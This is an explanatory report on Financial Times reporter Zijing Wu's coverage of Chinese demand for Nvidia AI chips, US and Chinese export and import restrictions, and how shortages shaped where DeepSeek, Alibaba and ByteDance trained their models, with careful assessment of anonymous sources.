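# Zijing Wu's reporting on Chinese demand for Nvidia AI chips

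## The reporter, the chips and the rules on selling them

Zijing Wu covers Asian technology from Hong Kong for the Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper. Since 2025 she and her colleagues have closely followed Nvidia's sales of AI chips to Chinese companies, which want far more of them than they can get. Nvidia is an American company whose processors most AI developers use. The United States has export controls that forbid the sale of advanced chips to China or require a license for it, and Beijing restricts purchases of some chips that Washington allows. As a result, the number of chips that companies want, the number they have permission to buy and the number that arrive can differ by hundreds of thousands, and most of the people who know the real figures have reasons not to disclose them.

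Wu was a Bloomberg News reporter in London and Hong Kong for six years, then an investment manager and director at Meridian Capital for a decade, before the FT hired her in February 2025, according to Roush (2025), in *Financial Times hires Wu to cover Asia tech*. The Marketing Society's profile, *Zijing Wu*, adds that she invested in Chinese start-ups, covered deals and billionaires for Bloomberg, and is now the FT's Hong Kong bureau chief as well as its Asia tech correspondent. Contacts from her years as an investor may help explain why so much of her reporting relies on people inside Chinese technology companies, but this is a guess because those people are anonymous.

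### What an AI chip does

Running an AI model means doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers, and an AI chip does many of these calculations at once. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, explains the two measures of a chip that matter most. Total processing performance is a score for how many calculations a chip can complete per second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move on and off the chip per second. A chip that calculates fast but has little bandwidth spends much of its time waiting for data.

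Training means building a model by having it learn from a very large body of data. The developer runs enormous numbers of linked chips together for a long period, and those chips need to score high on both measures. Since 2018 the computing power behind a leading training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year, by McGuire's figures. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Each request takes comparatively little calculation, and bandwidth is often the tighter limit. A chip with most of its calculating speed removed can therefore still be useful for running a chatbot, which is probably a large part of why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's weakened chips.

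Chinese buyers have strong reasons to prefer Nvidia's chips for training AI models over Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the processing power of Nvidia's H200, with a score of 12,032 against 15,840, and bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second against 4.8, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. But McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, found that the 910C performed only 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing performance as the H200.

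Software accounts for some of the shortfall. The software for Huawei's chips malfunctions easily and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank. This hurts training more than inference, because a training run uses all its chips together and a fault in one can hold up the rest. IFP concludes that developers train Chinese models overwhelmingly on American chips.

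Huawei also can't make enough AI chips itself. The US Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put that company's output at 300,000 to 400,000. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a figure of four to five million for Nvidia that year. McGuire and IFP both argue against selling China stronger chips, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The specifications they start from come mostly from the manufacturers.

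### Four chips in order of strength

Four Nvidia chips appear repeatedly in the FT's stories. The B200 is the strongest for training, followed by the H200, the H20 and then, probably, the RTX Pro 6000D.

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's generation, Hopper. Estimates of how much better it is vary widely. Nvidia has advertised thirty times the H200's performance in inference, but IFP found that this figure compared the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for Hopper. Nvidia had assumed, for instance, that the Blackwell chips would store each number in four bits and the Hopper chips in eight. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise, and Hopper chips can get part of the same benefit. Nvidia had also compared the generations chip for chip, although the H200 is cheaper and a buyer can get more of them for the same money. IFP estimated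 that, per dollar, the two generations perform nearly equally on many kinds of inference, with Blackwell up to five times better on the work that suits it best. In training, its advantage was about 1.5 times.

The H200, released in 2024, was still a powerful chip when Washington moved to allow its sale to China. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented computing clusters mainly used Hopper chips. The H200 has since fallen further behind Nvidia's newest chips. In November 2026 the company announced that it had shipped Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

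The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. McGuire estimates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, while IFP estimates almost six times.

The RTX Pro 6000D is harder to rank. It has a newer design and is technically a Blackwell chip. When officials and reporters say that Washington bars Blackwell from China, though, they mean data-centre models such as the B200. According to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*, Nvidia gave it a cheaper type of memory and left out NVLink, the fast direct connection that lets its chips work as one. Another Tom's Hardware article lists 84 gigabytes of memory and 19,968 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its small calculating units, compared with 24,064 cores in the full RTX Pro 6000. Nvidia intended the chip for inference. A company could train a small model on it, but the lack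 of NVLink makes it a poor choice for training a big one, so it comes last here.

### What Washington has allowed

In its 2025 fiscal year, which ended that January, Nvidia made $17.1 billion in revenue from China and Hong Kong, about 13 per cent of its total, Quartz reported from the company's annual filing. In August 2025 Huang called the Chinese market a $50 billion opportunity for the year if Nvidia could offer competitive products there, which he was lobbying for.

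The controls began in October 2022, when the United States banned the export to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better. Nvidia responded with a weakened chip, the H800. The United States banned the H800 too in October 2023, and the H20 replaced it, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000D (B40) Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new limits, so for a while it could sell the chip freely.

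That ended in April 2025, when the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and sales stopped. The administration reversed the decision about three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Under terms that became public in August, Nvidia could sell H20s if it gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue.

This arrangement was uncertain. Gordon (2025) reports in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had expressed an "expectation" of its 15 per cent but had published no regulation to that effect. Nvidia warned in a filing that any such demand might expose it to lawsuits. It had shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter just ended and left such sales out of its forecast, though Kress said they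 might bring in as much as $5 billion in the next quarter if political tensions eased.

In autumn 2025 President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 and that the government would take a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra). AMD, Nvidia's American rival, got the same offer for its MI325X.

The detailed rule followed on 15 January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Until then its officials had started from the presumption that they would refuse a licence for a chip like the H200. Now they would judge each application on its merits, provided that the chip had a processing score under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6.5 terabytes per second.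 The H200 fits under both ceilings with room to spare. An exporter must also certify that:

- no American customer will wait longer because of the sale;
- shipments of the product to China will come to no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave for China.

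Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing condition means that a chip bound for China has to enter the United States first. Alongside the new rule, Washington raised tariffs on chips covered by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The tariff is 25 per cent. This gave the government a published way to collect its share of H200 sales, which it never had for the H20.

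Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS). Huang had for years made a related argument, that keeping Nvidia out would let Chinese rivals grow and take its place. McGuire and IFP answer that Chinese factories already sell every AI chip they can make and still fall far short of demand, so an H200 would add to China's computing power and displace very few Chinese chips. The dispute is partly about quantity. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest; a few tens of thousands would not.

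The actual numbers have stayed well below McGuire's scenario. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips out of the 3.4 million chips that American exporters asked to send, according to records a House committee released in November 2026 (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000.

Deliveries were slower still. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far. But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that these sales had stopped. She gave no reason (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping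 US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026), though Beijing had itself been restricting H200 imports. A new US rule that took effect two days later extends the controls to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### Insiders, contracts and filings

The House committee's licence records are about as solid as evidence on this trade gets, but they are easy to misread. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they prove that it gave permission but not that any chips reached Tencent. The 3.4 million figure is also not a reliable measure of Chinese demand, because an exporter who expects officials to cut the number has good reason to ask for more.

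Wu and her colleagues have mostly had to work without such records. Many of their stories about orders rely on unnamed insiders, and it is hard to see how else anyone could report them. A Chinese regulator that wants companies to stop buying a chip can call in their managers and tell them without publishing anything, so only the people in the room know what it asked for and how firmly. Readers can't check what those people say, whether they saw the whole picture, or what they stood to gain by talking. A story is more credible when another news organisation reports the same thing from its own sources, though both reporters may have spoken to the same person. It is more credible still when a company or government later does something that fits.

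Stories about how developers train their models have the same weakness to a greater degree. An engineer on the team knows which chips it used and what went wrong with them, but few outsiders do, and a developer that has had trouble with Chinese chips has little reason to disclose it.

Readers can check the names, dates and amounts in a contract or company filing for themselves. But a contract that reaches a reporter describes only one deal, which may be typical of the trade or an exception that left a paper trail. Filings also tend to report something slightly different from what a reader wants to know, such as where customers were billed for chips rather than where the chips went. For one quarter of 2025, Nvidia reported $10.1 billion of revenue from customers with invoices in Singapore, but said in the same filing that the products almost always went elsewhere.

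An FT story from early 2025, which Quartz summarised, drew on both documents and unnamed sources. In the documents, which the newspaper had seen, China's economic planning agency asked companies to use energy-efficient chips in new data centres, a standard that the H20 did not meet. The sources said that the agency had advised Alibaba, Tencent and others against buying the H20, but that officials were not yet strictly enforcing the rule and H20 sales had not suffered.

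## What insiders said about orders and Beijing's limits on them

### The rush for H20s

In early 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence, but its biggest customers there, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent, doubted that this would last and hurried to order. Two people with direct knowledge of the transactions told The Information, an American technology news site, that Chinese companies including these three ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. That nearly equalled Nvidia's revenue from China in its entire previous fiscal year.

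Nikkei Asia, a Japanese-owned business publication, reported different figures in an article that KrASIA republished. One person briefed on the matter said the three companies had asked Nvidia for around one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. Another source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

The two Nikkei Asia figures, $12 billion and a million chips, imply a price of $12,000 per chip. That is the top of the $10,000 to $12,000 range that Reuters later gave for the H20, as cited in Benzinga's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying* (2025). Because the two figures came from different people, this match mildly supports both.

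The Information's $16 billion doesn't contradict them. It may cover more buyers, and many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the kind of memory Nvidia uses in Blackwell chips, according to Chen in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. That version presumably cost more. Benzinga wrongly merged the two reports when it wrote that a million H20s represented more than $16 billion of orders. Each chip would then have cost more than $16,000, well above the price in the same article.

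The companies received far fewer chips than they had ordered. Nikkei Asia's source said that Nvidia shipped several billion dollars' worth before the licence requirement stopped sales in April. Nvidia's results are consistent with this. Benzinga reported that the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, which would be between 380,000 and 460,000 chips at Reuters' prices.

A claim about ByteDance's own stockpile is much less reliable. In the South China Morning Post, Chen cites a report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing that ByteDance had built up about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of chips and sold some to Tencent and Alibaba. ByteDance called the report untrue. The amount is also hard to believe, since it equals four-fifths of Nvidia's China sales in its 2025 fiscal year. Caijing's sources may have counted chips that ByteDance had ordered but not received.

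### Beijing's pressure on buyers

Chinese officials were already discouraging H20 purchases during this rush. The FT reported on the energy rules on 26 March 2025, citing the planning agency's documents and two people familiar with the matter, according to Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*.

Quartz reported that the rules threatened Nvidia's best-selling chip in China and that the company sought a meeting with the agency's chair, Zheng Shanjie. In public, Nvidia praised its products' "superb energy efficiency" and called for changes to the US export controls, according to ESG Post's *Nvidia shares drop 5% amid Chinese environmental regulatory concerns*. But $16 billion of orders in the same quarter suggests the FT's sources were right that enforcement was lax.

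The pressure became more direct after Washington agreed in July to let H20 sales resume. On 12 August the FT, with Wu on the byline, published a story about Chinese purchases of the chip. Reuters and Bloomberg published findings from their own sources that day, and The Information had a report too. They disagreed about how far the regulators had gone, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases* shows:

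- Reuters, citing three people, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and other agencies had called in companies including Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to explain their purchases. The people said that officials had not ordered anyone to stop.
- Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that several companies had received official notices discouraging use of the H20, mainly for government or national security work.
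- The Information reported that the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

The companies' next actions fit Reuters' version best. In early September, Alibaba and ByteDance were still pressing Nvidia to confirm that it would fill their H20 orders, according to Benzinga's summary of Reuters reporting. Companies ordered to suspend all purchases would be unlikely to do that. Different officials may also have taken different positions, or a manager may have mistaken a request for an explanation for an order to stop. When the only record of an instruction is people's memory of a meeting, three honest accounts can easily differ on how strict it was.

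Reuters' sources said the officials asked why companies needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers, and worried that paperwork Nvidia wanted for US government review might contain client data. The previous month, the CAC had summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in.

### The September order and its correction

On 17 September Wu and her colleagues, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the CAC had issued a much firmer instruction, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had started testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers.

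The FT's story at first said that the regulator had told companies to stop buying "all" Nvidia AI chips. The FT then removed the word "all", and Bloomberg corrected its summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. The correction matters because a ban on all of Nvidia's AI chips would have included the H20, which Chinese companies had tried to buy by the hundred thousand, while the narrower claim covers only one chip that is poor for training large models and that companies had just begun to test. The headline on Bloomberg's corrected summary still says "Nvidia AI Chips", so people who read only the headline could easily have thought the order covered all of them.

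The narrower claim held up well. About eight hours after the correction, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) also reported, from its own sources, that the CAC had told companies that week to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Bloomberg's sources gave the same figure of tens of thousands of planned purchases. Some of these sources may also have been the FT's, but Bloomberg at least had enough to publish the order as its own finding.

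In December, soon after Trump approved the H200, Wu reported that Beijing planned to limit access to it. Chen and Gorin write in *China May Curb Nvidia Chip Imports Despite US Ban Being Lifted* that China's foreign ministry gave no details when asked about this. Wu also reported that month on an official procurement list that favours domestic AI chips. The list was consistent with guidance, described in a news article on LexisNexis, to keep foreign chips, including the H20, out of big state data-centre projects.

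A plan that comes from unnamed officials or insiders is weak evidence when it is published, because plans change and people float them to get a reaction. But such a plan is unusually easy to test, and in this case readers had to wait only about a month.

### How the H200s got stuck

In mid-January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, Reuters reported. Its sources also said officials had warned technology companies against buying the chip unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons and didn't say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure.

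The FT reported on 16 January, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that companies making parts for the H200 had paused production after China blocked shipments. Nvidia had expected more than one million orders from Chinese clients, and its suppliers had been working around the clock to start shipping as early as March, according to *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments* (Dey, 2026). Reuters couldn't immediately verify the FT report.

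A week later the outlook seemed to reverse. Bloomberg's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) reported that regulators had given Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance approval in principle to prepare purchases and discuss amounts. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Beijing was close to formally approving imports. Its sources may well have been right about the meetings, but the inference was wrong, or at least very early. By 5 March the FT was reporting that Nvidia had stopped making its chips for China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026).

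Washington kept approving buyers through the spring and had licensed about ten Chinese companies by May. This made little difference, because each purchase also needed approval from China's planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies, including DeepSeek, that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

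Chips finally arrived in meaningful numbers that summer. On 18 August the FT, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks and that a few other companies might soon get similar shipments. The United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted the rest kept outside the mainland, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators said companies could send those chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the power to run them.

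The figure of 100,000 is lower than the 150,000 chips Tencent had approval for in the licence records released by the House committee. The difference could be because those records include AMD's chips, or because they came out three months after the FT's story.

Reuters' reporting in November supports the FT's delivery figures. One person told Reuters that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Two people said about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval. In August, Tom's Hardware had reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000, mostly for Chinese customers.

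### Comparing 20,000 chips with one million

The million chips that Nvidia expected to sell was its own forecast of orders from all its Chinese customers, made before Beijing had shown how strict it would be. The 20,000 were the chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by the middle of August, and more came later. The ratio between the two figures, 2 per cent, is therefore not the share of Chinese demand that was met. The best available guide to how many chips Beijing would eventually have allowed is The Information's figure of under 200,000.

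Nvidia's accounts can be used to check roughly how many more came. The company sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would be $120,000 per chip if it had sold only 20,000. Reuters' source said unofficial sellers in China were by the end of October asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price is perhaps $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy nearly 70,000 chips, which fits with "several" companies having received 10,000 each.

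The same sum could not have paid for the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong. It would come to $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them. When Nvidia stopped shipping in November, Kress told investors that its forecast included no further licensed Hopper sales to China, but she didn't say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne).

### Six million orders for a workstation card

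While the H200s sat in Hong Kong, Chinese companies placed large orders for a weaker chip, the RTX Pro 5500, which needed no American licence. It is a Blackwell workstation card, like the RTX Pro 6000D that the CAC had blocked a year earlier. Two people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them at about $11,400 each, worth over $35 billion in total. Orders from all Chinese customers passed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

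Nvidia couldn't fill these orders. One of Reuters' sources said the company could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, half of what China alone had asked for. Another said Nvidia had told partners to expect 5 to 10 per cent of their requests. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that buyers expected about 1 per cent within four months, and that one large buyer projected internally that deliveries would reach 700,000 by the end of 2027.

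Here the shortage came mainly from Nvidia's limited production, whereas Beijing's approvals had held up the H200. But the orders give reason to doubt every order figure in this trade. A company that expects to receive a tenth of what it orders has a reason to order ten times what it needs, and it risks little if the supplier has already said it can't deliver. Six million is therefore a poor estimate of how many cards Chinese companies would buy. Still, they very likely want many more than they can get, given the prices they pay for H200s on the unofficial market.

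It is less clear why Beijing would accept orders for millions of one workstation chip after stopping orders for tens of thousands of another. Chinese companies mainly want the RTX Pro 5500 for inference, which Beijing reportedly wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. Regulators may have become more worried about the shortage of computing power, or they may not have intervened yet because so few of the cards have arrived.

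### The dispute over selling to China

When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia warned, as Huang had for years, that the controls would help its competitors. Huawei can use the money it earns from customers who can't get Nvidia's chips to develop better ones, and Chinese developers who get used to Huawei's software have less reason to return to Nvidia. Huang also told Trump and his cabinet that the United States would benefit if China's AI industry depended on American hardware. In April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

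Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake in this argument, but its central prediction is plausible. By the company's own figures, its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95 per cent in 2022 to zero, which left Chinese suppliers with a captive market. They may not be able to take advantage of it, because Huawei's output is limited and DeepSeek had trouble training on Ascend chips.

American critics of the sales want to preserve the US lead in AI by keeping Chinese developers short of computing power. They also fear that the Chinese military would benefit. Nvidia replied in August 2025 that the H20 was "not a military product" and that China had enough domestic chips for its own government's operations. This reply does not address indirect military use, since a commercial developer can use Nvidia chips to build a model that the military later adopts.

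Beijing wants to make sure its own chipmakers have customers. It could have had hundreds of thousands of H200s in 2026 but chose to leave most of them in Hong Kong, even though China's largest technology companies wanted them. This is a problem for Huang's argument, because selling chips can make China dependent on Nvidia only if Beijing lets companies buy enough of them, and Beijing has been careful not to.

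Beijing's caution has partly achieved what the critics wanted, since far fewer H200s reached the mainland than Washington had approved. But the critics still have good reason to worry. If The Information is right that Beijing was willing to approve H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips, then the few that got in were going to the work where Chinese chips are weakest. Huawei would keep much of its market, and Chinese developers would still get help with their most advanced models. That would serve Beijing better than either unrestricted sales or a complete American ban.

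## How the shortage changed where and how Chinese models are trained

DeepSeek was using Nvidia chips for training and Chinese ones for inference about a year before Beijing reportedly favoured that split. It had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, Wu and her colleagues reported on 14 August 2025. In November they reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had dealt with the shortage by training models on Nvidia chips in other countries.

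### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on a tiny budget. Three people told the FT that Chinese officials then encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. In mid-August the two companies were still trying to make R2 compatible with Ascend for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025).

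Many outlets repeated the story, and one retelling could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) says the three anonymous sources spoke to Reuters, but the details match the FT's so closely that Reuters was probably summarising the FT. SiliconANGLE also dates the official pressure to after Washington stopped H20 sales in April, while the other accounts date it to after R1's release in January. In SiliconANGLE's version, officials were asking DeepSeek to give up chips it could no longer buy.

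DeepSeek's own actions support part of the account. Soon afterwards it released V3.1, an update to its main model, and announced on the Chinese platform WeChat that it had trained V3.1 with an eight-bit number format designed for Chinese chips that would come out soon. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, had no built-in support for such formats. So DeepSeek was preparing for Chinese hardware that hadn't been released yet, as one would expect of a company that wanted to use Huawei's chips but had found the current ones inadequate. However, the FT's sources are still the only evidence that a training run failed.

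### Why training is harder on chips than inference

The FT's sources complained of the same poor software that IFP described. They also said Ascend chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower links between chips. These weaknesses matter most in training, where the chips depend on one another at every step.

A run is a very long series of steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and works out how the model's numbers should change. The chips then exchange and combine their results, update the model and begin the next step together.

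Stability matters because training requires many chips to keep working for a long time. DeepSeek's V3, the model that preceded R1, took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to the company's research paper, which Gregory Allen cited in testimony to a House committee. That would keep 2,000 chips busy for 58 days. If each chip broke down only once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, the run would still have about one breakdown a day. After each one, the developer might have to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If chips failed ten times as often, recovery might take up much of the run.

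Chips can't start the next training step until they have exchanged their results, so slow links leave fast processors idle. The software also has to coordinate this work and keep the arithmetic accurate, because a small error repeated over thousands of steps can ruin a model without stopping the run.

Inference is less demanding than training. Users' requests are independent of one another, and a fairly small group of chips can handle each one. If a server fails, the company sends the request to another. The engineers also have only one finished model to get working, and they can take their time tuning the software for it.

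In July 2025 Huawei showed CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei said the system beat Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 on total calculating speed, memory and bandwidth, although it used far more power. SiliconANGLE reports that some analysts praised it, but others thought the chips still had problems with stability and with the connections between them.

### What became of R2

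DeepSeek had planned to launch R2 in May 2025, and chips were only one reason it missed the date. Labelling the training data, which means attaching correct answers or descriptions to examples for the model to learn from, also took longer than expected, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges* and TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems*. Slow labelling would have delayed R2 on any chips. TrendForce cites the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, which blamed poor domestic data and a severe shortage of high-end chips, and a June Reuters report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with the model's performance.

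The delay could have had many causes, so its length is weak evidence of how bad the Ascend chips were. The failed training run is much better evidence.

The FT also reported that R2 might come out "in the coming weeks", but it didn't, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to have released any model under that name. V3.1 combined ordinary answers with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, as R1 did. The next major model was V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview on 24 April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek most likely merged its work on R2 into its main series, but this is an inference from the order of the releases.

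### Training on rented chips abroad

Most large Chinese developers had less reason than DeepSeek to struggle with Ascend, because they could rent Nvidia chips abroad. In November 2025, Wu and her colleagues reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which make Qwen and Doubao, two of the strongest Chinese model families, were training their latest models in data centres across south-east Asia. The FT's sources said offshore training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April. The Irish Times republished the story as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*.

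Typically, the Chinese company leased a data centre that a non-Chinese company owned and operated. Many such data centres in Singapore and Malaysia have the same high-end Nvidia chips that American developers use. Alibaba and ByteDance also used data centres in the region to serve their cloud customers outside China, and Chinese companies were looking for more capacity in places such as the Middle East.

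Some work had to stay in China because the companies may not take private data out of the country. A developer can train a general model abroad, mostly on text that isn't confidential. But if a Chinese bank wants a version trained further on its customer records, the developer has to do that training in China, on the chips it has there. Chinese companies were increasingly using domestic chips for inference.

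The central claim, that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models offshore, rests on two people with direct knowledge. The story also quotes a Singapore-based data centre operator, who earns money from such customers, calling the region "an obvious choice" and the practice legal. Alibaba and ByteDance didn't respond to the FT. Later events, described below, leave little doubt that Chinese companies depended heavily on rented overseas chips, but they don't show which versions of Qwen or Doubao the companies trained there.

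### Why the leases were legal

US export controls traditionally applied to the transfer of goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power receives the results of its calculations but never takes possession of a chip. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an opinion that providing computing capacity this way fell outside its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

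An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that this requirement is older than the diffusion rule. If ByteDance had bought chips for its own Malaysian data centre, the seller would have needed a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance.

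The FT said the leases were legal because Trump had scrapped the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had designed to close this loophole. That is roughly right, but leasing had already been legal for years before the rule was written. Published in January 2025, the rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with easier terms for some countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but that month BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

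The rule would mainly have affected how many Nvidia chips a data centre in Malaysia could get. It also put controls on "closed" model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when the developer keeps them private. These controls might have made it harder to bring a closed model back to China after training it abroad, but they would have had little effect on Qwen models, which Alibaba publishes for anyone to download.

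### Where DeepSeek got its Nvidia chips

The FT described DeepSeek as an exception. It trained its models in China, on a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips it had built up before the US bans took effect, and it worked closely with Huawei, which kept engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters.

DeepSeek's history makes this plausible. Its parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that such firms often run their own data centres. The H800s that trained V3 were also legal to sell to China until October 2023. But an old stockpile explains V3 much better than it explains V4, a far larger model that came out about 16 months later.

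In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. According to the report, the smugglers had first installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it on. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and that the idea seemed far-fetched, but that it would pursue any tip. Later, before DeepSeek released V4, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls.

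None of these statements came with evidence the public could check, and everyone involved had something to protect. Smuggling on this scale would embarrass Nvidia, which was lobbying to sell more to China and often can't see where its chips go after a server maker sells them. The official may have wanted to explain away a strong Chinese model, or may just have been repeating The Information's report with government authority behind it. DeepSeek's insiders would be unlikely to tell a newspaper that the company used banned chips.

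The accounts can also be reconciled. In all of them, DeepSeek trains its models in China, and a company can own both an old legal cluster and a newer illegal one. The FT's account is probably incomplete. It is uncertain whether the missing part is smuggled Blackwells, but two separate reports make that more likely than either would alone.

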